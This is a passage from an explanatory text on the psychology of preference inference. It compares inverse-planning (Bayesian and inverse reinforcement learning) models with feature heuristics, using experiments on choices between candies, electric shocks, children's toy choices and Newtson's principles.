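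Two of the mazes are identical except that one has a gap in a wall. In both, the agent takes the same path around the end of the wall. If the wall is solid, the early part of that path fits goal B as well as goal A. If the wall has a gap, an agent heading for B would have gone through it, so going around is evidence against B. People who watched the animations also judged B less likely when there was a gap. Counting the agent's moves can't explain this difference, because the moves are the same in both mazes.

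Something similar can happen on Alice's way to lunch. Suppose she is going to either the deli or the noodle bar, and an observer thinks both equally likely. She can cut through a courtyard or follow the street, and the walk takes this many minutes:

| | Through the courtyard | Along the street |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | 4 | 6 |
| Noodle bar | 6 | 5 |

Suppose each minute lowers Alice's utility by 1, and $\beta = 1$. She sets off along the street. She would do this with probability $1/(1 + e^2) = 0.12$ if she were going to the deli, and $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73$ if she were going to the noodle bar. The observer's probability that she is going to the noodle bar therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.86. If the courtyard is locked and Alice knows it, she has to take the street either way, and the probability stays at 0.50.

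So far the observer has learned only where Alice is going. To learn how much more she values noodles, the observer can give each place a utility and compare complete plans. There are four plans, one for each combination of place and route, and a plan's utility is the place's utility minus the minutes of walking. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise assign probabilities to whole sequences of decisions, so the probability of each sequence depends on all the alternatives.

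Suppose the courtyard is open and Alice takes the street to the noodle bar. The probability of this plan is 0.22 if she values the two places equally and 0.66 if noodles are worth 3 more to her. An observer who initially thought both possibilities equally likely now gives the second a probability of 0.75. If the noodle bar were ten minutes further away by either route and she still went, that probability would be 0.95. The long walk is informative because she turned down a shorter one. Walking time also gives the observer a unit for preference strength, since a difference of 3 means that noodles are worth three extra minutes of walking to her.

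Many route choices like these have been recorded outside the laboratory. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learned the route preferences of more than 25 taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving. They used these preferences to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed trip.

### Inferring a whole reward function

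In the maze, the observer has to identify only one goal, but a person may care about many things along the way, such as avoiding a steep hill or passing a bakery. In the general problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, the observer tries to recover a reward function from what someone does in various situations. A reward function assigns a value to every state the person could be in. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir put a prior on reward functions and update it from the observed actions. Their likelihood has the same exponential form as the maze model, except that $Q$ is now the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally.

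They kept a full posterior because the same behaviour can fit very different rewards. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state. Its best action there leads back to that state 40 percent of the time and to each of two other states 30 percent of the time, so the agent may value any of the three. Their priors express different expectations about how rewards are distributed across states. One suits problems where most states have rewards close to zero, and another suits problems where a few goal states have large rewards and the rest have very small ones.

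Testing a possible set of utilities takes much more computation in inverse planning than with bags of candy, where the computer just adds a few numbers and takes exponentials. To test a reward function, the computer first has to work out the best way to behave in every state, because the value of each rejected action depends on what the person would have done next.

Ramachandran and Amir reduce this computation with a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step, the computer tries a slightly different reward function and checks whether the old best behaviour is still best. It computes a new plan only if some other action has become better, starting from the old plan, which usually needs little change. Whether it moves to the new reward function depends only on the ratio of the two functions' posterior probabilities. The marginal likelihood is the same in both and cancels,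 so the computer never needs to calculate it.

Small problems can still be solved exactly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers how much a walker values different restaurants from the walker's routes. It limits each utility to a small set of values and evaluates every combination, much as the eight-row table does for three candies.

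Ramachandran and Amir prove that someone acting on a person's behalf needs only the mean of the posterior over that person's reward functions. The plan that is best for the mean reward function also has the smallest expected loss over all the reward functions the person might have. So a colleague fetching lunch for Alice should choose the meal with the highest expected utility, even if another meal is more likely to be her favourite.

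## Which account better predicts people's judgments of preference strength?

Inverse planning predicts people's judgments about candies better than feature heuristics do. For electric shocks, the two approaches perform similarly, but a single feature fits many individuals' judgments better than inverse planning does. The main evidence is a card-sorting experiment that Jern and colleagues first reported in 2011 and reanalyzed in 2017 using different measures.

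### Sorting 47 choices

Jern and colleagues gave 85 undergraduates 47 cards each. Every card showed a choice that someone had made, with a column of coloured rectangles for each option. For 43 of the students, the columns were bags of candy, and they sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X. For the other 42, the columns were sets of electric shocks, and the person had to accept one set. They sorted the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. Position 1 was the weakest evidence and position 47 the strongest. Tied cards shared the average of their positions, so five cards tied for weakest each counted as 3.

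The cards show every possible choice with up to five attributes that meets these conditions:

- The chosen option contains X.
- No two options are the same.
- No option contains the same attribute twice.
- An attribute can appear in several options only if the chosen option has it.
- If any attribute appears in several options, all options have the same number of attributes.

The first condition is there because the question is about X, and the next two keep the number of cards finite. The last two exclude choices that Jern and colleagues considered less useful for testing inverse planning, such as {X,A} over {A}, where anyone who likes candy would take the bigger bag. Apart from those exclusions, the researchers could not pick cards that suited their model.

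After two candy judges and three shock judges were excluded as outliers, 41 candy judges and 39 shock judges remained. On average, the candy judges placed {X} over {A,B,C,D} highest, at 44.4. The lowest were the five cards with only one bag, followed by eight cards on which every bag contained X.

### How well inverse planning did

Jern and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation to compare the students' average order with the orders produced by the four ways of scoring a choice. The correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

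| Criterion | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute utility | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) | 0.90 (0.82 to 0.94) |
| Relative utility | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) | 0.93 (0.88 to 0.96) |
| Likelihood | −0.51 (−0.70 to −0.26) | −0.28 (−0.52 to 0.01) |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.85) | 0.59 (0.36 to 0.75) |

The two criteria that use all of Bayes's rule do far better than the two that use only part of it. The likelihood criterion comes out negative largely because it gives its best score to cards with only one option, which the students ranked lowest.

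These correlations need a baseline, because part of the task was easy. On 13 of the 47 cards, X is in every option, so the choice gives no evidence about X. In both conditions, the students' average order put all 13 below the other 34. A rule that ranks those 13 cards below the rest, and treats the cards within each group as tied, therefore has a correlation of 0.77 with the students' order, which is higher than the marginal likelihood criterion's correlation.

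Leaving out those 13 cards makes the test harder. For candies, the averages that Jern and colleagues published still correlate at 0.98 with absolute utility, so the model also predicts the finer distinctions. For shocks, the correlation drops to about 0.76 for absolute utility and 0.88 for relative utility.

With candies, the clearest mismatch between the model and the students is among the 13 easy cards. The model ranks them all equally, but the students ranked the cards with a single bag below those on which every bag contained X. Jern and colleagues suggest that a single bag makes it obvious that nobody made a choice.

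They also tried two other assumptions about how people choose. The probit model did about as well as the logit rule, with correlations of 0.97 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. The other, a linear rule, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to its utility. Under that rule, a person who values every candy at 4 would take one candy over a bag of four a fifth of the time, whereas under the logit rule they would almost never do so. The linear rule's correlation was still 0.96 for candies, but only 0.71 for shocks. The rule also had to be modified for shocks, because without the change it makes an option worth −2 more likely to be chosen than one worth −1.

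Jern and colleagues also varied the prior's mean and spread over a wide range, and the correlations hardly changed. This makes the fit more convincing, but we can't tell from the experiment which prior people use, because the students only put cards in order and many different priors produce nearly the same order.

### The contest with features

Jern and colleagues fitted the weighted feature model to the same 47 cards, using every possible subset of the ten features described earlier. They looked for the smallest subset that matched inverse planning with the absolute utility criterion. For candies, no subset did, even though the model's weights were fitted to the rankings it had to predict. For shocks, two features were enough to beat inverse planning.

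A model with many adjustable weights can match quirks of the data used to fit it and then predict new data poorly. To check for this, Jern and colleagues randomly split the cards into 37 for fitting the weights, 5 for choosing the best subset of features and 5 for the final test. They repeated this 500 times. They also tried lasso regression, using the second group of cards only to choose the size of its penalty on large weights. The table shows the average correlation on the test cards, with the standard deviation across repetitions in brackets.

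| Model | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning (absolute utility) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.90 (0.11) |
| Weighted features, best subset | 0.77 (0.26) | 0.69 (0.34) |
| Weighted features, lasso | 0.85 (0.21) | 0.88 (0.20) |

For candies, inverse planning clearly predicts people's judgments better than the feature model, whether the feature model is fitted with best-subset selection or the lasso. For shocks, the result depends on the fitting method. Inverse planning is well ahead of the best-subset version but only 0.02 ahead of the lasso version, a difference much smaller than the variation between splits.

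With only five cards, swapping two neighbouring cards in an otherwise perfect order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The best-subset method also used five cards to choose among 1,023 subsets of the ten features. Many subsets probably did about equally well, so the choice may often have come down to chance. Some of the method's poor performance is therefore likely due to how it selects features. The lasso figures are a fairer estimate of how well the ten features can predict people's judgments.

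Only the 2011 analysis includes the ranked feature model, which sorts the cards by one feature at a time. Jern and colleagues measured a model's error as the average number of positions between its ranking of a card and the students' ranking. Inverse planning's ranking differed from the average candy ranking by 2.3 positions per card, on average, under either criterion. They then compared both feature models with each candy judge's own ranking. Each model needed at least four features to match inverse planning for most judges. Even with all ten features, the weighted model failed to match inverse planning for 14 of the 41 judges.

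### One judge at a time

An average can hide how individuals reason. Suppose some students look only at how many options the person rejected, and others only at how many candies are in the chosen bag. Their average ranking would depend on both, so it could resemble inverse planning even though no student reasoned that way.

In 2017 Jern and colleagues therefore repeated the first comparison for each judge separately, to find how few features could match inverse planning. For most judges in the candy experiment, the feature model needed at least four features. For 13 of the 41, even ten were too few (the 2011 count of 14 used the other measure of error). The feature model did much better in the shock experiment, where a single feature fitted the judgments of 21 of the 39 judges better than inverse planning did. Seven judges required at least four features, including five for whom the feature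 model never matched inverse planning.

Jern and colleagues point out that five different features were each the best fit for at least one of the 21 people, and the feature approach gives no way to predict which feature a given person will use. This is a fair criticism of the approach as a theory, but it doesn't make inverse planning a better description of those 21 people, since people may well differ in the shortcuts they use.

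The comparison was also uneven in two ways. The feature model used whichever feature best fit each judge's ranking, while inverse planning had nothing to adjust. Inverse planning also had to use absolute utility for everyone, although some of the shock judges seem to have been thinking about relative utility.

The card that shows {X,A,B,C} over {D} illustrates the second problem. Accepting four shocks to avoid one ranks highest of all 47 cards on absolute utility and far lower on relative utility. The shock judges gave it an average rank of 28.5, in the middle of the range. Their rankings had a standard deviation of 14.4 positions, the largest for any card in either condition. The candy judges, for whom the two criteria agree, gave it an average rank of 12.6, with a standard deviation of 4.6.

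Jern and colleagues clustered the shock judges by how similar their rankings were. Absolute utility closely matched the average ranking of one group of ten judges (correlation 0.97), and relative utility closely matched that of a group of 13 (0.96). Neither criterion did well for a third group of six (0.66 and 0.77), and the remaining ten judges did not fit into any sizeable group. So one or other form of inverse planning describes the groups containing 23 of the 39 judges. But allowing a different criterion for each group gives inverse planning some of the flexibility that the feature model had.

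The 2011 analysis grouped the same judges slightly differently, matched each group with the criterion that suited it, and compared that criterion with the best two-feature model for each person. Absolute utility did better for seven of the eight judges in the first group, and relative utility for eight of the 12 in the second. Features did better for all nine judges in the two smaller groups. Even with this more favourable matching, inverse planning doesn't account for everyone.

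The shock judges also agreed less with one another. The average correlation between one judge's order and the group's order was 0.76, compared with 0.90 for candies. Less agreement makes the average order noisier and therefore harder for any model to predict.

Noise does not fully explain inverse planning's errors for shocks, because they followed a pattern. Jern and colleagues found that four features helped predict these errors: the number of chosen attributes, the number of forgone attributes, the number of forgone options and whether X was in every option. For candies, only the last feature helped. One of the errors for shocks involved the choice of X over a set of four others. Under inverse planning, this choice is almost no evidence of tolerance for X, but the judges gave it an average position of 23.5, well above the 13 cards on which X was in every option. Perhaps some judges counted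 the avoided shocks as things the person had rejected, as they would have counted forgone candies.

Jern and colleagues suggest another possible reason: people reason differently about losses and gains. Research on people's own decisions has found such differences, and a model that only flips the sign of every utility would not capture them.

### How much the contest settles

The candy result is hard to dismiss because the judges largely agreed with one another, the model had no fitted weights, and its advantage held for individuals as well as for the average. But that advantage was over one brainstormed list of ten features, combined in a simple sum or a strict ranking.

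Other heuristics could do better. The weighted model adds the same amount to the score for each forgone candy, whether it is in a big bag or a bag of its own. The model includes the size of the largest forgone bag as a separate feature, but can only add its effect to the others. A rule that directly compared the chosen bag with the largest forgone bag might capture more of what the students were doing. But each such addition makes the list of features more like a model of how tempting each option was, which is what inverse planning starts with. Adding features also makes overfitting worse when there are only 37 cards to learn from.

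The test cards also came from the same small family of choices as the training cards. Inverse planning makes predictions for longer menus and repeated choices, but the correlation of 0.98 is no evidence that people's judgments would match those predictions.

The students' rankings also don't show how much more they thought one person liked candy X than another person did. The experiment supports inverse planning as an account of which choices people treat as stronger evidence of a preference, but it doesn't test whether people correctly infer how strong the preference is.

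### Could heuristics be how people do the calculation?

A defender of heuristics can accept that inverse planning predicts the students' answers and still hold that the students reached them by looking at features, because no one thinks they drew millions of random utilities in their heads.

Jern and colleagues discussed this reply in 2011, using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. An account at the computational level describes the problem a mind is solving and what a good solution would be, while an account at the level below describes the steps that produce the solution. For example, long division and a pocket calculator solve the same problem by different steps, so we can't tell from a correct description of division which one someone used.

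The researchers set out in advance how they would interpret each result. If both approaches fitted well, both could be right, with inverse planning describing the problem people solve and features describing the steps they take to solve it. If inverse planning fitted better, psychologists should look for another account of the steps. If features fitted better, inverse planning would be the wrong account of the problem.

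They concluded that the second case held. They considered the feature approach psychologically implausible because the feature models needed so many features to do as well. As an alternative, they mentioned sampling, a mental version of the random draws in which a person imagines only a few possible sets of preferences. By 2017 they were less critical, writing that the analyses exposed the feature approach's limitations but did not discredit it.

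The milder verdict fits the data better. The students had the cards spread out on a table and could move them around, which makes four features more manageable than they may be in a snap judgment about a friend's lunch. Someone could first set aside the cards where X is in every bag, then look for big rejected bags, and settle the rest by counting options. The argument from complexity doesn't apply to the shock judges whom one feature fitted best.

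Final rankings can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because a good shortcut and a good calculation give similar answers. Records of how people sort the cards would be more useful. If a student relies on features, she should take longer on crowded cards and use only one or two features under time pressure. If she imagines a few possible choosers, her answers should vary from one attempt to the next, especially for choices that few people would make.

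### What children infer

Children also take account of what a person could have chosen instead. In Kushnir, Xu and Wellman's *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (2010), 3- and 4-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one kind, such as red discs, out of a box. Depending on the condition, that kind made up 100, 50 or 18 percent of the toys in the box. Each child then picked the toy Squirrel liked from a disc and two other toys, and repeated the task with new objects. On average, children picked the kind Squirrel had taken 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when it made up half the toys and 1.67 times when it made up 18 percent. Guessing would give an average of 0.67.

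Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explained these results with essentially the same model that Jern and colleagues later used for adults. If Squirrel doesn't care which toys he gets, he takes five discs in a row with probability 1 from a box containing only discs, 1/32 from a box that is half discs, and about 1/5,300 from a box that is 18 percent discs. If a disc is worth 2 units of utility more to him than any other toy, the logit rule gives probabilities of about 53 percent for the half-disc box and 9 percent for the 18 percent box. Taking five discs is therefore equally likely whether he likes discs or is indifferent when the box contains only discs, but liking them makes it 17 times as likely when half the toys are discs and about 480 times as likely when 18 percent are.

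The model's predictions came close to the children's choices, with one exception. The model predicts that children will guess when the box holds only discs, but they picked the disc somewhat more often than chance, though the difference was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues improved the fit by assuming that Squirrel could have done something other than take a toy. They made this change after seeing the data, but it can be tested, because it implies that the preference for the disc should disappear if children know that Squirrel has to take something.

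Younger children show a similar pattern. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman found that 20-month-olds inferred a preference when the toys an adult took didn't match the mix in the box. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, the adult played happily with the toys whether they made up 18 or 82 percent of the box, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when the toys were scarce. Lucas and colleagues also cite a study in which 16-month-olds saw an adult choose a boring toy six times. When exciting toys had been available in greater numbers, 44 percent of the infants later offered the adult a boring toy, compared with 9 percent when the boring toy had been the only option.

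Of the studies with children, one by Hu and colleagues, reported by Lucas and colleagues, bears most directly on preference strength. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. A count of choices favours B, seven to five, but 86 percent of the 4-year-olds said the puppet preferred A. When each toy was paired with a new one, 82 percent expected the puppet to prefer A to the new toy, 57 percent B and 36 percent C. So the children distinguished degrees of liking, and they relied on consistency more than on the number of choices. Their inference was also fairly bold, because a puppet that liked A only as much as B, and so chose A over C 70 percent of the time, would still choose A five times out of five with probability 0.17.

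Lucas and colleagues also use the model to explain when children realize that other people have different tastes. In a study by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult enjoyed raw broccoli and disliked crackers, the opposite of what most of the children liked. When the adult then asked for food, 69 percent of the 18-month-olds' offers were broccoli, but only 12.5 percent of the 14-month-olds' were. Lucas and colleagues argue that a child with little evidence may reasonably assume that everyone has the same preferences. As the child sees more choices, that assumption fits them less well, and it becomes more probable that each person has their own preferences.

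The simulation of this shift is weaker evidence than the fit to the adults' cards, because the researchers had to make up what a typical child sees. They assumed, for example, that a child observes ten times as many of her own choices as anyone else's. With equal prior belief in the two theories, the simulation also predicted that offers of crackers would rise with experience before falling, but the study showed no such rise. The fit was better when the simulated child began 90 percent sure that everyone's preferences were the same.

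Older children do treat preferences as personal. *When Choices Are Not Personal* (Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues, 2015) again used objects that made up 18, 50 or 100 percent of those available. Preschoolers took one person's selections as a sign of only that person's preference.

None of this decides between inverse planning and feature heuristics. The main rival that Lucas and colleagues tested was elimination by aspects, a different model of how people choose, in which a person discards options that lack some desired feature until one is left. A simple version couldn't account for several of the basic findings, and a more elaborate one fitted worse than the logit model. Neither version is a heuristic that infers preferences directly from surface features of a choice. A child who noticed only how rare the chosen toy was would put the three boxes in the same order as a child who used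 Bayes's rule, and a child who compared how often the puppet took each toy when it was available would rank A above B.

### Newer evidence and a rival heuristic

Some later papers treat the adult results as established. For example, *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites the 2017 experiments as validation. Other studies test whether the approach extends to new kinds of evidence.

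Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, applied inverse planning to decision times. In their model, a chooser gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough, which usually happens sooner when the difference in utility is larger. They showed 415 people videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Each extra second lowered viewers' ratings of how much the person preferred the chosen item by about 2.9 points on a 50-point scale. Forty viewers ignored the time and always gave the maximum rating.

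In another experiment, viewers saw someone choose A over B quickly and A over C slowly. Inverse planning implies that C is closer to A in value, so the person should prefer C to B. Viewers predicted this preference more often than chance, although it can't be inferred from the two choices without their speed.

These results fit inverse planning, but they also fit a simple rule that faster choices mean stronger preferences. Gates and colleagues tested a prediction that could distinguish the two accounts: speed should affect judgments more when the chooser is careful, because a careful person's decision time is more informative than a careless person's. In three experiments, people inferred stronger preferences from faster choices and from more careful choosers. The predicted interaction between speed and care was statistically significant in one experiment (p = 0.04), borderline in another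 (p = 0.08) and absent in the third (p = 0.48). Gates and colleagues say that larger samples are needed to settle the matter. So far, there is only weak support for this interaction, which is the part of the model that a pair of simple rules wouldn't predict.

Barasz, Kim and Evangelidis (2019) propose the value-weight heuristic, which isn't among the ten features. In seven studies, observers who saw someone choose an option with an extreme attribute, such as a candidate with an extreme policy position, tended to infer that this attribute had driven the choice. Barasz and colleagues show that this heuristic can lead to mistakes.

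An inverse planner would often draw the same conclusion. Suppose an option's utility includes the amount of some attribute multiplied by the weight the person gives it. Under the logit rule, the evidence for a larger weight then depends on how far the chosen amount exceeds the average amount the person would be expected to choose. Choosing an extreme option over moderate ones is therefore strong evidence that the attribute matters to the person. If every candidate in an election holds the same extreme position, the difference is zero, so a vote is no evidence about that position's weight, but an observer who looks only at the chosen candidate would still infer a strong motive.

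## Which choice sets make a heuristic misjudge preference strength?

A heuristic misjudges preference strength when the feature it counts changes but the strength of the evidence doesn't, or vice versa. Many pairs of the 47 cards that Jern and colleagues gave their students show this. In the comparisons below, the standard is the average utility of X that inverse planning infers from each choice. A heuristic that conflicts with this standard is wrong only if people choose roughly as the model assumes, by the logit rule and with additive utilities. The estimate for each candy starts at 4, so a choice that provides no evidence about X leaves X's estimate at 4.00. The tables also give the students' mean rank for each card, from 1 for the weakest evidence to 47 for the strongest.

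### One big bag or several small ones

A person can give up candies A, B, C and D for candy X in five ways, depending on how the four are divided into bags.

| Rejected bags | Forgone options | Model's utility for X | Students' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B,C,D} | 1 | 5.73 | 44.4 |
| {A} and {B,C,D} | 2 | 5.59 | 44.1 |
| {A,B} and {C,D} | 2 | 5.57 | 42.5 |
| {A}, {B} and {C,D} | 3 | 5.38 | 43.2 |
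| {A}, {B}, {C} and {D} | 4 | 5.16 | 42.3 |

An observer who counts forgone options would reverse this order, and one who counts forgone candies would rank all five choices equally. The model's order comes from the exponentials in the logit rule. If every candy is worth 4, a person would choose X over the bag of four about once in 163,000 times, and over four single candies once in five. The students also ranked the bag of four first and the four single candies last, though only about two positions apart.

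The size of the largest rejected bag is a better guide here, but it fails on other pairs. Someone who takes X over {A,B,C} rejects a bigger bag than someone who takes X over {A,B} and {C,D}. But the model gives the first choice a slightly lower utility (5.52 against 5.57), and the students ranked the two equally, at 42.5.

The students did not follow the model exactly either. The model gives 5.16 both for X over {A,B} and for X over four single candies, so under the model, rejecting one pair is as strong evidence as rejecting four singles. The students ranked the four singles at 42.3 and the pair at 37.8, perhaps because they gave some weight to the number of things rejected.

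The top estimate for X is only 5.73, although the observer expected the rejected bag to be worth 16, partly because the observer also lowers its estimates for the rejected candies. Each falls from 4 to 2.27, as much as the estimate for X rises. The bag is then still worth about 9, more than X, and the observer attributes the remaining difference to hidden factors.

### Candies that appear in every bag

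Suppose someone takes {X,A} over {A,B}. Under the logit rule, the probability of that choice is

$$\frac{\exp(u_X + u_A)}{\exp(u_X + u_A) + \exp(u_A + u_B)} = \frac{\exp(u_A)\exp(u_X)}{\exp(u_A)\,[\exp(u_X) + \exp(u_B)]} = \frac{\exp(u_X)}{\exp(u_X) + \exp(u_B)}$$

Candy A cancels because the person gets it either way, leaving the probability of taking {X} over {B}. The prior treats all the candies alike, so the choice is exactly as strong evidence about X as taking {X} over {A}. The same is true with more shared candies or more bags, as long as every bag contains the shared candies.

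| Choice | Model's utility for X | Students' mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| {X} over {A} | 4.61 | 30.5 |
| {X,A} over {A,B} | 4.61 | 28.5 |
| {X,A,B} over {A,B,D} | 4.61 | 28.6 |
| {X,A,B,C} over {A,B,C,D} | 4.61 | 26.1 |
| {X} over {A} and {B} | 4.88 | 37.7 |
| {X,A} over {A,B} and {A,C} | 4.88 | 33.8 |
| {X,A,B} over {A,B,C} and {A,B,D} | 4.88 | 33.0 |

The students ranked every choice with shared candies a little below the matching choice without them. The rankings fit two explanations. The students may have seen the shared candies as possible reasons for taking the chosen bag, even though the person could have had those candies anyway. Or they may have assumed that each extra candy in a bag adds less than the one before, so the difference between X and B matters less to someone already getting A.

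Heuristics that count candies can't always reproduce this cancellation. A shared candy raises the number of chosen candies, which suggests a weaker preference, and the number of forgone candies, which suggests a stronger one. With one rejected bag, the two effects cancel in a weighted sum if the counts have equal and opposite weights. With two rejected bags, each shared candy adds one to the chosen count and two to the forgone count, so the effects no longer cancel under the same weights. Newtson's principles avoid this problem because they count only unique attributes.

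When every option contains X, X cancels out of the comparison, so even a surprising choice is no evidence about how much the chooser likes X. Taking {X,A} over {X,B}, {X,C} and {X,D} is as surprising as taking {X} over {A}, {B} and {C}, but the model's estimate for X is 4.00 after the first choice and 5.05 after the second. The students' mean ranks for the two choices were 10.5 and 40.6. The first choice is good evidence of liking A, whose estimate rises to 5.05, but an observer who took any unlikely choice as a sign of liking X would attribute that preference to X.

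A heuristic can handle this case by checking whether X is in every option, but the check gives only a yes or no, while the evidence varies by degree. When someone chooses {X,A} over {B,C}, the estimate for X is 4.48. When they choose {X,A} over both {X,B} and {C,D}, it falls to 4.37. The evidence is weaker even though the person rejected more, because if all the bags had equal value, they would get X half the time from the first menu and two-thirds of the time from the second. The students' mean rank also fell, from 24.0 to 22.7. The check gives the same answer for both menus because each has at least one bag without X.

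### From candies to shocks

With electric shocks, the estimate for X starts at −4, and a less negative estimate means the person finds the shock more tolerable. Each pair of rows in this table changes one thing about the choice.

| Choice | Candies: utility | Candies: mean rank | Shocks: utility | Shocks: mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X} over {A,B} | 5.16 | 37.8 | −3.88 | 24.2 |
| {X,A} over {B} | 4.12 | 17.9 | −2.84 | 30.2 |
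| {X,A} over {B,C,D} | 4.88 | 29.5 | −3.86 | 21.3 |
| {X,A} over {B}, {C} and {D} | 4.25 | 23.0 | −2.45 | 38.7 |
| {X} over {A} | 4.61 | 30.5 | −3.39 | 29.9 |
| {X} over {A} and {B,C,D} | 5.59 | 44.1 | −3.39 | 31.9 |

In the first two rows, A moves from the rejected bag to the chosen one. This weakens the evidence of a strong preference if the items are candies, but strengthens it if they are shocks.

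The next two rows keep the same three rejected attributes but split them across options. Splitting weakens the evidence of a strong preference when the attributes are candies and strengthens it when they are shocks, because someone might realistically choose a single shock but not a set of three. The students' judgments fit this pattern in both conditions, and the difference for shocks was more than 17 positions. So counting forgone options gives the right order for shocks, although it gave the wrong order for candies when the number of forgone candies was fixed.

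The last two rows add an option with three attributes to the menu. For candies, rejecting this option raises the estimate by almost one unit. For shocks, it leaves the estimate unchanged to two decimal places, because hardly anyone would take three shocks when one is available. The students moved the choice up by 13.6 positions for candies and by 2 for shocks.

Separate signs for candies and shocks can handle these reversals, but they don't help when the same option has both good and bad attributes, which Jern and Kemp note is the case in most everyday decisions. Suppose a candy X is worth 1 or 2 to someone, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the person chooses it over another candy worth 1. The logit rule and Bayes's rule then give a probability of 0.49 that X is worth 2. If a second candy worth 1 comes with X, the probability is only 0.45. If a mild shock worth −1 comes with X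 instead, the probability is 0.55, because the person accepted the shock to get X. The chosen option has two attributes in both cases, so counting attributes can't distinguish them.

### Newtson's conflict

Jern and colleagues use candies to recreate the comparison on which Newtson's two principles disagree. Rachel takes {X} over {C} and {E}, and Lee takes {X,A} over {B,C} and {D,E}. One principle implies that Rachel has the stronger preference for X because she chose fewer candies, while the other implies that Lee does because Lee turned down more. Jern and Kemp report that Newtson and others saw no logical reason for chosen attributes to matter more than forgone ones. Yet Newtson's participants had judged that the person in Rachel's position had the stronger preference.

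Inverse planning gives the same answer. Each person chose among three bags of the same size, and the prior treats every candy alike. Averaged over the prior, each bag is equally likely to be chosen, so both choices have a marginal likelihood of 1/3. The two choices therefore differ as evidence only in how likely each would be if X were worth a lot.

Suppose again that each candy is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. Rachel's choice then matches the one in the earlier eight-row table, except that the rejected candies have different names, so the probability that X is worth 2 to her is 0.556.

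If X is worth 2 to Lee, his bag is worth 3 or 4, depending on A. Each rejected bag is worth 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. Averaged over these possibilities, he takes his bag with probability 0.362 if it is worth 3 and 0.592 if it is worth 4:

$$0.6 \times 0.362 + 0.4 \times 0.592 = 0.454$$

By Bayes's rule, the probability that X is worth 2 to Lee is $0.4 \times 0.454 \div \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.545$, slightly lower than for Rachel. X is all of Rachel's bag but only half of Lee's, so how much he likes X affects his choice less. Even if X is worth 2 to him, A may be worth only 1, and he would then prefer a bag with two candies worth 2 each.

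All six of Newtson's comparisons come from pairing up four choices. The same calculation gives these probabilities that X is worth 2:

| | Rejects two single candies | Rejects two pairs of candies |
|---|---|---|
| Takes {X} | 0.556 | 0.610 |
| Takes {X,A} | 0.477 | 0.545 |

The conflict is between the top left and the bottom right, by far the closest of the six comparisons. Chosen attributes matter more than forgone ones there, but other menus reverse the order. On the students' cards, the model gives 4.61 for {X} over {A} and 4.48 for {X,A} over {B,C}, so having fewer chosen candies matters more. Adding one more candy to the rejected bag, so that the person takes {X,A} over {B,C,D}, raises the second estimate to 4.88, and having more forgone candies then matters more. A heuristic that always puts one feature ahead of the other will get one of these two comparisons wrong.

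### The replications

Jern and colleagues tested these predictions on 160 people recruited online. Each person saw one pair of choices and rated which chooser liked X more, on an eight-point scale with no neutral answer. Twenty people saw each of eight pairs. Six of the pairs were Newtson's. In the seventh, both choosers gave up three candies for X, but one chooser's candies were in a single bag and the other's were in three separate bags. In the eighth, one chooser made the same choice three times.

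The average rating went in the direction the model predicted for all eight pairs, with p = 0.010 for the conflict, p = 0.025 for one other pair and p < 0.001 for the remaining six. The tests were one-tailed, which is reasonable for the conflict because Newtson had already found an effect in that direction. But twenty people is a small sample for such a close comparison. The experiment also can't show how large the effects are relative to one another, because none of the 28 differences between pairs was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

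In 2011, Jern and Kemp reported an experiment with the same design and number of participants. A different test gave p = 0.059 for the weakest result and p < 0.02 for the other seven. The 2017 paper says earlier versions of the work appeared at conferences, so the 2011 data are probably the same and should not count as a second replication.

The card-sorting experiment, which contains a two-bag version of Newtson's conflict, better supports the answer to it. The students gave {X} over {A} a mean rank of 30.5 and {X,A} over {B,C} a mean rank of 24.0, a gap of 6.5 positions. There were 41 students, each sorting 47 cards, and they had no reason to pay special attention to this pair. They were less sure about the case in which the model favours more forgone candies. They ranked {X,A} over {B,C,D} at 29.5, well above the 24.0 for the smaller rejected bag but just below {X} over {A}.

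In 2011 Jern and Kemp also ran the eight comparisons with shocks, using 320 people, 40 per pair. The model predicts that all but two of the comparisons will reverse, the exceptions being repeated choices and Newtson's conflict. Repeated choices should not reverse because choosing a shock three times suggests a greater tolerance for it, just as choosing a candy three times suggests a greater liking for it. In Newtson's conflict, Rachel's options all have one shock and Lee's all have two, so the average unpleasantness of a shock cancels within each menu and only the differences between shocks matter.

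The results for shocks were weaker than for candies. Four of the eight results were statistically significant, and three of the other four went in the predicted direction. People's ratings also varied more. Jern and Kemp suggest that people may find it harder to reason about unpleasant options, or that shocks are unfamiliar and chores would have been easier. The students' cards again provide a check on the conflict. With shocks, they ranked {X} over {A} at 29.9 and {X,A} over {B,C} at 22.8. This is the same order as for candies, as the model predicts.

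### When fitted weights carry over

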